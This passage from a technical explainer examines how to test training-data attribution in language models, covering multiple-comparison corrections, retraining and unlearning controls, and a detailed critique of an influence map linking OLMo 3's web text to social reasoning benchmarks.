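The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually more suitable for a map of topics. It aims to keep the expected share of findings that are false below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k/576. Every bin up to the last rank whose p-value is below its limit counts as a finding. Here are five invented p-values, the smallest of the 576.

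| Rank | p-value | Limit | Finding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000087 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 0.000174 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00020 | 0.000260 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00030 | 0.000347 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.000434 | No |

If no later p-value falls below its limit, the procedure gives four findings, while Bonferroni's correction gives one. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Bins scored on the same model share errors, so their tests may not fit either case. Dividing every limit by a further 6.9 (the sum of 1/k for k from 1 to 576) extends the guarantee to any kind of dependence, but the procedure then misses more real differences.

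If the p-values come from counting bootstrap draws, 2,000 rounds are not enough, because the smallest p-value they can produce is about 1 in 2,000. A p-value of 0.000087 requires more than 11,500 rounds.

Neither correction helps if the standard errors are wrong. If they are four times too small, as in the example with three runs, a bin that seems to be two standard errors from the average is really half a standard error away. About 62% of bins with no real difference would then appear significant in an uncorrected test, giving about 360 false findings instead of 29.

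### Retraining without the group

The most direct test is to remove the group, retrain and measure the query again. One model trained with the group and one trained without it are not enough, because two runs on identical data also differ. A good design trains several seeds of each of these versions:

- the full data;
- the data without the group;
- the data without a random group of the same size, with a new random group for each seed.

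Removing a random group of examples controls for the effect of training on less data. The random group should match the tested group in number of tokens rather than documents, since one legal contract can be as long as fifty forum posts.

A researcher who removes only the highest-scoring documents in a topic needs a different control, which is to remove random documents from the same topic. Comparing the two shows whether the scores add information beyond the topic label. If both removals hurt the model equally, the topic matters but the ranking within it has not helped.

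If the result varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, detecting a difference of Δ four times out of five takes about 16(σ/Δ)² runs of each version, and slightly more when that number is small. For a benchmark whose standard deviation is half a point, detecting a loss of one point takes about 4 runs of each version, and detecting a loss of half a point takes about 16.

Removing only the top topic also tests only one end of the ranking. A more informative test is to remove some topics with high, middling and negative scores and compare the predicted effects with the measured ones. Kowal and colleagues filtered by concept from both ends of the ranking. With ten topics, the rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely by chance.

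### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues removed groups of sentences defined by content. They trained GPT-2-type models on a full corpus, and on the same corpus without the sentences that a filter had matched to a grammatical pattern or a fact. They then tested whether the models preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one, or picked the right name to complete a fact. The table shows results for their largest models.

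| Removed | Accuracy with full data | Accuracy without the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words such as "any" and "anymore" in negative contexts | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Certain questions with "which" | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% |

The 32-point fall is about five times the sampling error expected from its 100 test pairs. In the smallest models, trained on 68 million tokens, removing sentences with words such as "himself" raised accuracy on that pattern by 3.6 points.

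The small net changes in facts combine much larger losses and gains. On the general corpus, the model trained without the group had a net loss of about 22 of 601 facts. It lost 52 facts that the full model had, so it must have gained about 30 others. On Wikipedia, it lost 261 and gained about 160. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by competition between answers, since a model that has seen less about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of another country. Training noise could also explain them, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind and presented the data in a different order. Training with several seeds and removing a random group of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

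They then took the questions that only the full model got right and checked whether influence scores identified the removed text. For most combinations of pattern, method and corpus size, the average score was higher in the removed group than in the rest of the corpus. Lists of the top ten sentences were less reliable. With the largest models, at most 86% of the top ten came from the removed group for phrases like "there are few", 30% for "himself" and similar words, and 35% for facts. This supports comparing group averages, but the scores measured the difference in influence between a correct and an incorrect sentence, and most real queries have no such pair.

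### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and studied how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they used EK-FAC influence scores to select the 1,600 examples estimated to be most helpful to this behaviour and the 1,600 estimated to be most harmful. They retrained the model after deleting each set and after doubling its weight, and did the same with random sets.

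Neither change reliably beat the random sets. The effects were unstable during training and were sometimes the opposite of what was expected. Changing the weight or using 800 or 3,200 examples instead did not produce a consistent pattern either. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting the most helpful examples and deleting the most harmful ones both gave 82.5% on one safety benchmark. Random deletion gave 80.6% and no deletion gave 84.1%.

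Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each question and replaced its answer with a refusal. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the models then declined.

| Model | No change | Random set rewritten | "Helpful" set rewritten | "Harmful" set rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
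| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The scores had therefore identified examples relevant to the behaviour, but they failed to predict the effect of changing those examples' weight, which is what an influence score is meant to do. This may be because the scores were for the probability of 300 model refusals, while the test counted how often the model refused in practice. It may also be that 2.5% of the data is too little to have an effect detectable above the noise. These sets also came from the extremes of a ranking, so the result does not show how well the scores would predict the effect of removing a topic.

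A positive control, in which the right answer is known, helps interpret failures like this. In the post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of test prompts. Each method then selected 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
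| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model as judge | 97% | 0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0% |

Removing the bad data reduced misalignment, so the experiment could detect a real effect. Influence scores found well over half of the bad advice, but removing data by these scores reduced misalignment only slightly more than removing data at random. The comparison of internal activity found a little less of the bad advice but reduced misalignment far more. The post gives one rate per method, so training noise may account for some of this difference.

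### Unlearning instead of retraining

Retraining a large language model without each topic usually takes too much compute. Unlearning instead trains the finished model a little further so that it loses what it learned from a group of training data. *GUDA* uses unlearning on image generators to estimate what they would produce if they had not been trained on a given style or kind of object. Matlin and colleagues used unlearning on topics of web text.

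Unlearning a group of documents can give a different result from retraining without them. A common form of unlearning raises the loss on the group's documents. This can go too far, because a model that never saw those documents would still predict them fairly well from what it learned elsewhere. A sensible point to stop is when the loss matches the loss on similar documents that were never in the training data. The extra training can also damage abilities unrelated to the group. To check for this, the researcher can unlearn random documents until their loss has risen by the same amount, then test both models on an unrelated benchmark.

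Retraining and unlearning differ more basically when the training data is redundant. In the earlier example, two documents both give a river's length. Retraining without one of them changes nothing, but unlearning one may erase the fact, because the model stores it only once. Unlearning is therefore closer to a test of whether the model uses what the group taught than a test of whether it needed the group to learn it.

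### Why random subsets are a poor test for topics

These tests are still needed when the linear datamodelling score is good. The score also compares summed influence with retraining, but it uses random subsets, whose mix of topics hardly varies. If a topic has 10,000 documents, a random half of the corpus contains about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50, so nearly every subset includes between 49% and 51% of the topic. Removing the whole topic is a change of a hundred standard deviations, far larger than any the score tests.

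This matters even if effects add up exactly. Suppose each document's true effect has two parts: an individual part with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a topic part of +0.3 in half of the topics and −0.3 in the others. Removing a topic of 10,000 documents would then have an effect of about +3,000 or −3,000. A method that measured the individual parts perfectly but missed the topic parts would put every total near zero. Its correlation with the true effects of random halves would still be

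1/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96,

because individual parts account for nearly all the difference between one random half and another. An evaluator would conclude that the method was excellent, although it could not tell a helpful topic from a harmful one.

The fix is to draw the subsets by topic, so that each training run includes or omits whole topics at random. This needs no more runs than the usual test, but Hong and colleagues trained about 5,000 models for each setting (100 subsets with 50 seeds each), even though their models were small digit classifiers. For a language model, a few well-chosen topic removals are more realistic.

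### Removing an artist's work

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied how much an image generated by a diffusion model changes when a single image, person or artist is missing from the training data. Diffusion models generate an image by removing random noise step by step.

To avoid retraining for every removal, each generator averages the predictions of several smaller models, each trained on a different selection of the data. Switching off every model trained on an artist's work removes that artist from the generator. The selections are arranged so that every other artist's work was used to train at least one of the remaining models. In principle, twenty models are enough to do this for 184,756 images or artists.

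For each generated image, Dai and Gifford kept the random noise the same, removed each unit of the training data in turn and recorded the largest change to the image. They tested 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change shrank as the training data grew, whether they compared pixels or the content of the images. In one case, the closest match among 50,000 artworks to a generated landscape was a painting by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the generated image largely unchanged.

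They also checked the shortcut by training 1,282 ordinary models on handwritten digits and got the same result. This check covers only single images, and at most 1,024 of them. The evidence about artists is more limited than the evidence about images because it comes from only two generators, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000.

Each artist is a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain the result by itself. Dai and Gifford therefore divided a set of digit images into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, so the share removed was the same at every dataset size. The effect of removal still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. But the parts were random, so each resembled the data that remained. Removing a coherent topic might have a different effect, and Dai and Gifford note that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups.

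### What it means when nothing changes

Dai and Gifford conjecture that their result comes from redundancy, because the features that matter are spread over so many images that other images can replace any one artist's contribution. If so, an artist's work may have influenced training even if removing it changes nothing. A null result has several other possible explanations, and each calls for a different check.

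**The test may be too weak.** With three runs of each version and a standard deviation of half a point, the 95% interval extends 1.1 points either side of the measured difference. A measured loss of 0.1 points is compatible with a real loss of 1.2. The researcher should decide beforehand the largest loss that would be unimportant, and claim "no effect" only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

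**The removal may be incomplete.** A filter can miss documents, and text outside the group can teach the same thing indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a parallel study of 15 grammatical patterns by William Dai and colleagues. Dai's team removed influential sentences that their filters had not matched to the pattern, and this lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size.

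**The model may have learned the behaviour earlier.** In the data filtering experiments, training only on coding problems also produced habits such as presenting both sides of an argument. The model probably had these habits before fine-tuning, in which case removing fine-tuning data could not prevent them. Removing all the bold type from the training answers did not reduce bold type in the model's answers either. However, a commenter on Rosser and Lee's post reported that, in a quick replication, removing it from the right documents did help.

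A researcher can distinguish redundancy from irrelevance by adding the group to training data that lacks it. This means training on a small base dataset, with and without the group, and comparing the group's effect with that of adding random documents. A redundant group should help when its substitutes are absent, while an irrelevant one should not. The researcher can also remove the group together with its likely substitutes. If removing either alone doesn't matter but removing both does, they were substitutes for each other.

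This distinction matters more for some decisions than for others. A developer deciding whether to renew one licence can test the model without that source, because a redundant source can be dropped without losing performance as long as its substitutes stay. The same test is unsuitable for dividing payment among a thousand artists, because each artist could receive nothing even if the model would be useless without their combined work.

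## A worked case: which web text supports social reasoning

Matlin and colleagues studied which parts of a language model's training data support social reasoning, the ability to work out what people feel, want or are likely to do. They posted the study in June 2026 and added two more models in an August revision. The main result is a map of 576 bins, each with a mean influence score for each of four benchmarks.

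They score regions of the corpus because they consider document-level scores too noisy to show which regions support which abilities, and too brittle to support claims on their own, citing Basu and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues. Some of their own document scores are also hard to interpret. In additional tests, the document that recurred most was a tutorial the classifier had labelled as adult content. It scored very highly for six tests, including ones about negotiation, ambiguous pronouns and moral judgement.

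### From documents to a map

An attribution study requires knowing which documents the model trained on. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) explains that the researchers chose OLMo 3 for this reason. Ai2 developed the model and has published its training data, a corpus called Dolma 3. The study used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.

Dolma 3 has about 1.26 billion distinct documents. The WebOrganizer classifiers labeled 1.10 billion of them, all web pages or PDFs, with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which gives 576 bins. The largest bin has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, Social Life × Documentation, which has 436. The researchers therefore sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.68 million in total, and reached 10,000 in 559 bins. The map leaves out the collections of code, mathematics and reference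 works, so it can't show what they contribute to the STEM benchmarks.

The four benchmarks cross two subject areas with two kinds of ability.

| | Social | STEM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | SocialIQA, 10,000 questions about everyday situations | ARC-Challenge, 1,172 science questions |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences, 3,077 questions | MMLU STEM, 3,018 questions |

The scoring had four steps.

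1. For each benchmark, average the gradients of all its questions with their correct answers. This gives one query per benchmark.
2. Compute a TrackStar score for every sampled document and each query.
3. Take the mean score of each bin.
4. Standardise the 576 bin means within each benchmark.

A bin at +2 is therefore two standard deviations above the average bin. The scores are normalised similarities, so they do not predict how much worse the model would perform without the text. Because they are also standardised, a negative value means that a bin is below average, which does not prove that its text hurts. The project page of Matlin and colleagues describes negative bins as ones whose gradients oppose the benchmark's. That is probably right for very negative bins, since the original scores were roughly symmetric around zero, but the original score of a bin just below average could be positive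 or negative.

Two shortcuts affect every score. The document gradients come from the base model, but the query gradients come from a version further trained to follow instructions, and the method ignores the curvature of that further training. The settings also list batches of 1,024 tokens with truncation enabled, so the scores of long documents probably reflect only their opening pages. In many Documentation bins, documents average more than 4,000 words.

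If long or formal text scores highly for every query, subtracting one benchmark's map from another's largely removes that bias. It does not remove biases that depend on the query. For example, SocialIQA's questions are about people and their feelings, so conversational text may score highly because it matches their wording, even if it doesn't teach the model to reason about people.

### What the map shows

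Documentation was the strongest format for three of the four benchmarks, averaging +2.40 across topics for MMLU Social Sciences, +2.29 for MMLU STEM and +1.97 for ARC-Challenge. For SocialIQA it averaged only +0.44, and the strongest format was Customer Support, at +1.07. News articles were among the three lowest formats for all four benchmarks.

Matlin and colleagues compared whole maps by correlating the 576 bin scores of each pair of benchmarks. SocialIQA's correlations with the other three benchmarks were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22, though HCAI-Lab's page, which follows the revised study, gives the highest as 0.21. The other three correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.76 to 0.86 according to the June text and 0.53 to 0.86 according to two figure captions. SocialIQA is the outlier on either range, but only the wider range fits the study's outlier statistic, which is the average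 correlation among the other three minus SocialIQA's average correlation with them. The reported value is 0.52, and it would have to be above 0.63 if all three correlations among the other three were at least 0.76.

The 95% interval for this statistic runs from 0.23 to 0.76. It comes from resampling bins rather than documents, which is sensible because each bin holds about 10,000 documents, and resampling those would make almost any difference significant. The interval still describes only one trained model and one scoring configuration.

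The study also reports that social and STEM text separate more clearly for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest topic difference between the reasoning benchmarks, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge, was 0.91, for Literature. Between the two MMLU knowledge benchmarks, it was 0.63, for Software Development.

Bins about people do not dominate the top of SocialIQA's ranking. The second through eighth bins are all documentation, legal notices or structured data, mostly on industrial, health and household topics. Social Life × Q&A Forum is ninth. Of the top twenty bins, ten are conversational or personal and ten are formal. Creative writing is close to neutral, so stories in general do not explain the pattern.

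### One bin at +16

The first bin is Literature × Customer Support. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.75 for MMLU STEM and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge. It accounts for about 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's map. The published figures are enough to work out how the main results change without it.

| Result for SocialIQA | All 576 bins | Without this bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
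| Correlation with MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with MMLU STEM | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average for Customer Support | +1.07 | +0.42 |
| Difference from ARC-Challenge for Literature | +0.91 | +0.17 |

Customer Support's average covers 24 topics, so this bin contributes 16.0/24, or 0.67, of the 1.07. Without the bin, Customer Support's average is about the same as Documentation's.

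SocialIQA remains the least typical benchmark, so Matlin and colleagues are right that one bin does not create the whole effect. But that bin makes the effect look much larger. Literature's lead mostly disappears, and so does most of the evidence that the split is sharper for reasoning, since the next largest topic difference is 0.67 for Travel, compared with 0.63 for the knowledge pair. The last two rows of the table keep the original units. Standardising again would make SocialIQA's other scores about a third larger and could widen some of its topic differences, so the comparison needs recomputing from the bin means.

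Other parts of the result do not depend on this bin. SocialIQA's average is higher than the other benchmarks' by 0.59 for Social Life (interval 0.33 to 0.85) and lower by 1.76 for Documentation (interval 1.27 to 2.31). The interval for Literature is wider, from 0.01 to 2.94, as expected when a single bin supplies most of an average.

### A region, a website or a few documents

The bin has its full 10,000 documents, out of about 34,000 in the corpus, so a small sample can't explain the +16. But the bin's label doesn't fit its text well. WebOrganizer defines Customer Support as troubleshooting guides and Literature as literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and the humanities. The study describes the bin's text as short book-club questions and answers, averaging 245 words, with many uses of "I" and "you". Someone who saw only the label would probably imagine something else, such as a help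 page for an e-book reader.

Mislabelled pages could also make up much of the bin. The bin holds about one in 32,000 of the labelled documents, so if the classifier wrongly put one in 64,000 of all other pages there, half the bin would be mislabelled.

The standardised value does not show how scores are spread within the bin, because its unit is the standard deviation of bin means, which is far smaller than that of single documents. Suppose single documents have a standard deviation of 1 and bin means have one of 0.05. The bin's mean is then 0.8 above average. Every document could score 0.8 higher than usual, or a tenth of them could score 8 higher while the rest are ordinary. Normalising the gradients makes it unlikely that a handful of documents produced the whole value, but a few hundred might have.

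The bin was positive for all six of the main additional tests, but none of the eight recurring documents that the study lists for such tests comes from it. This is weak evidence that the positive results reflect a moderate shift across many documents rather than a few extreme ones.

The bin's median would help to settle the question, but the June version and HCAI-Lab's page give only the mean for each bin. A median far above those of other bins would mean that the typical document in this bin scores high, while a median similar to theirs would mean that the +16 comes from a minority of documents.

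Even a high median could be due to a single website. The researchers removed duplicates by document identifier, which catches repeated copies of one document but not thousands of similar pages from one site. If most of the bin came from a single book-club site with a standard page layout, nearly every page could have a high score, and both the mean and the median would describe that site. Counting the pages from each site and recomputing the mean with one page per template would test this.

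These checks need the scores of individual documents. HCAI-Lab lists these scores as public, but the project page describes them as deliberately withheld. Anyone with the scores could compute the medians without a GPU.

The book-club text has the highest average influence per document, but its bin contains only about one in 200,000 of the labelled tokens, so it adds little to the corpus total. When Matlin and colleagues weighted bins by their number of tokens, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical text and tutorials.

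### Other tests of social ability

Several other social tests give different results from SocialIQA, so a map for SocialIQA is not a map for social reasoning in general. ToMBench tests whether a model can track what people know, believe and intend. Its three strongest bins were documentation about health, politics and industry, and the fourth was Literature × Customer Support. The other sixteen of its top twenty were documentation, academic writing, legal notices or structured data. For NegotiationToM, which has questions about what negotiators want and believe, eighteen of the top twenty bins were these formal kinds of text.

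The results for Literature × Customer Support don't divide cleanly between reasoning and knowledge either. It ranked first for a group of MMLU questions on morality and the humanities, but its score was strongly negative for MMLU's social science questions. It also ranked first for a set of questions about justice, on which the model's accuracy was only 42.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model lacks the ability these questions test, so a high score on them can't show which text supports that ability.

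The model scored well above chance on most of the other tests, and Matlin and colleagues sorted the tests by accuracy before interpreting their maps, which is good practice. But the results suggest that the preference for interpersonal text reflects SocialIQA more than social reasoning in general.

### Unlearning the top documents

To test the scores causally, the researchers unlearned chosen documents by training small adapters (sets of added parameters) that made OLMo 3 worse at predicting them while preserving its performance on other text. For each of the 24 topics and each benchmark, they unlearned the 200 highest-scoring documents and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. Three seeds per topic gave 72 pairs for each benchmark.

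| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value, 72 pairs | Adjusted p-value, 24 topic averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.00001 | 0.022 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.227 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 | 0.384 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

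The SocialIQA result is clear. Its p-value of 0.00001 is too low because the calculation treats three runs on one topic as independent, but the test on topic averages is also significant. The evidence for MMLU STEM is weak, and there is none for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the top documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. But no unlearning had much effect on that benchmark, with an average loss of 0.3 points across 25 separate runs, so this test provides little evidence about its scores.

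The June version describes the random groups as equal in size to the top groups, while HCAI-Lab reports 1,000 random documents and 200 top documents. If unlearning more documents does more damage, the larger control group would make the SocialIQA result stronger.

SocialIQA may be the benchmark that unlearning damages most easily. When Matlin and colleagues unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge, SocialIQA lost 1.8 points on average, about six times as much as ARC-Challenge. Their stopping rule may contribute to the damage. They normally continued unlearning until the chosen documents were as hard to predict as shuffled versions had been for the original model. A model never trained on the documents would still predict them better than shuffled text, so the procedure probably removes more than what the model learned from them. If unlearning the top documents causes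 more general damage than unlearning random ones, that damage would appear first on SocialIQA. A useful control would be to unlearn documents from the same topics that rank highest for another benchmark, and compare the loss on SocialIQA.

### What the unlearning supports

No run unlearned a topic-format bin. The main comparison stays within one topic and ignores format, so it tests whether the scores identify documents that matter more to SocialIQA than others on the same topic. It therefore supports the ranking of documents, tested in groups of 200, even though the study set out to avoid document scores. Paulo and colleagues' experiments with bad advice gave similar support to groups of top-ranked examples.

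The evidence for ranking topics is poor. In a separate set of runs, the researchers unlearned 2,000 documents from each topic. Unlearning Education & Jobs caused the most damage on average, including a 2.7-point drop on SocialIQA. But unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning many of the topics, which makes these losses hard to attribute to topic. These runs also used only documents of at least 512 tokens, which probably excluded most of the short book-club text responsible for the +16.

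The highest bin for both MMLU benchmarks was Industrial × Documentation, which makes Industrial the obvious topic to unlearn. When Matlin and colleagues unlearned its top documents for each benchmark, accuracy on the other three benchmarks changed about twenty times as much as accuracy on the intended one. When they unlearned the top Literature documents for SocialIQA, most of the damage fell on that benchmark, but unlearning random Literature documents concentrated the damage there even more. Other ways of choosing the topic and documents gave mixed results, though generally better ones for SocialIQA. They conclude that attribution scores predict the effect of unlearning imperfectly.

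In an additional experiment, unlearning the Social Life topic reduced accuracy on three social parts of ToMBench by 24 points more than a control did, with an interval from 11 to 38 points, while unlearning science text had almost no effect. Yet Social Life had only a middling influence score for these questions, and across all 24 topics the rank correlation between influence and the accuracy lost through unlearning was about zero. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses what it learned from text about social life, but it is also evidence against using the influence map to find such topics.

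The August revision repeats the study on Comma and DCLM, two other 7-billion-parameter models with public training data. According to its abstract, the selective effect of unlearning held on both, but the map was specific to each model and corpus. One possible reason is that the same label covers different text in different corpora, which could easily happen with a small, oddly named bin like Literature × Customer Support. Another is that the bin scores vary between training runs. Training a second model on Dolma 3 with a new seed and scoring the same documents would help separate the two explanations.

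The evidence supports using the map as a list of regions to read and then test by removing them. Ai2 cautions against treating the findings as a recipe, for example by adding literature to improve social reasoning.
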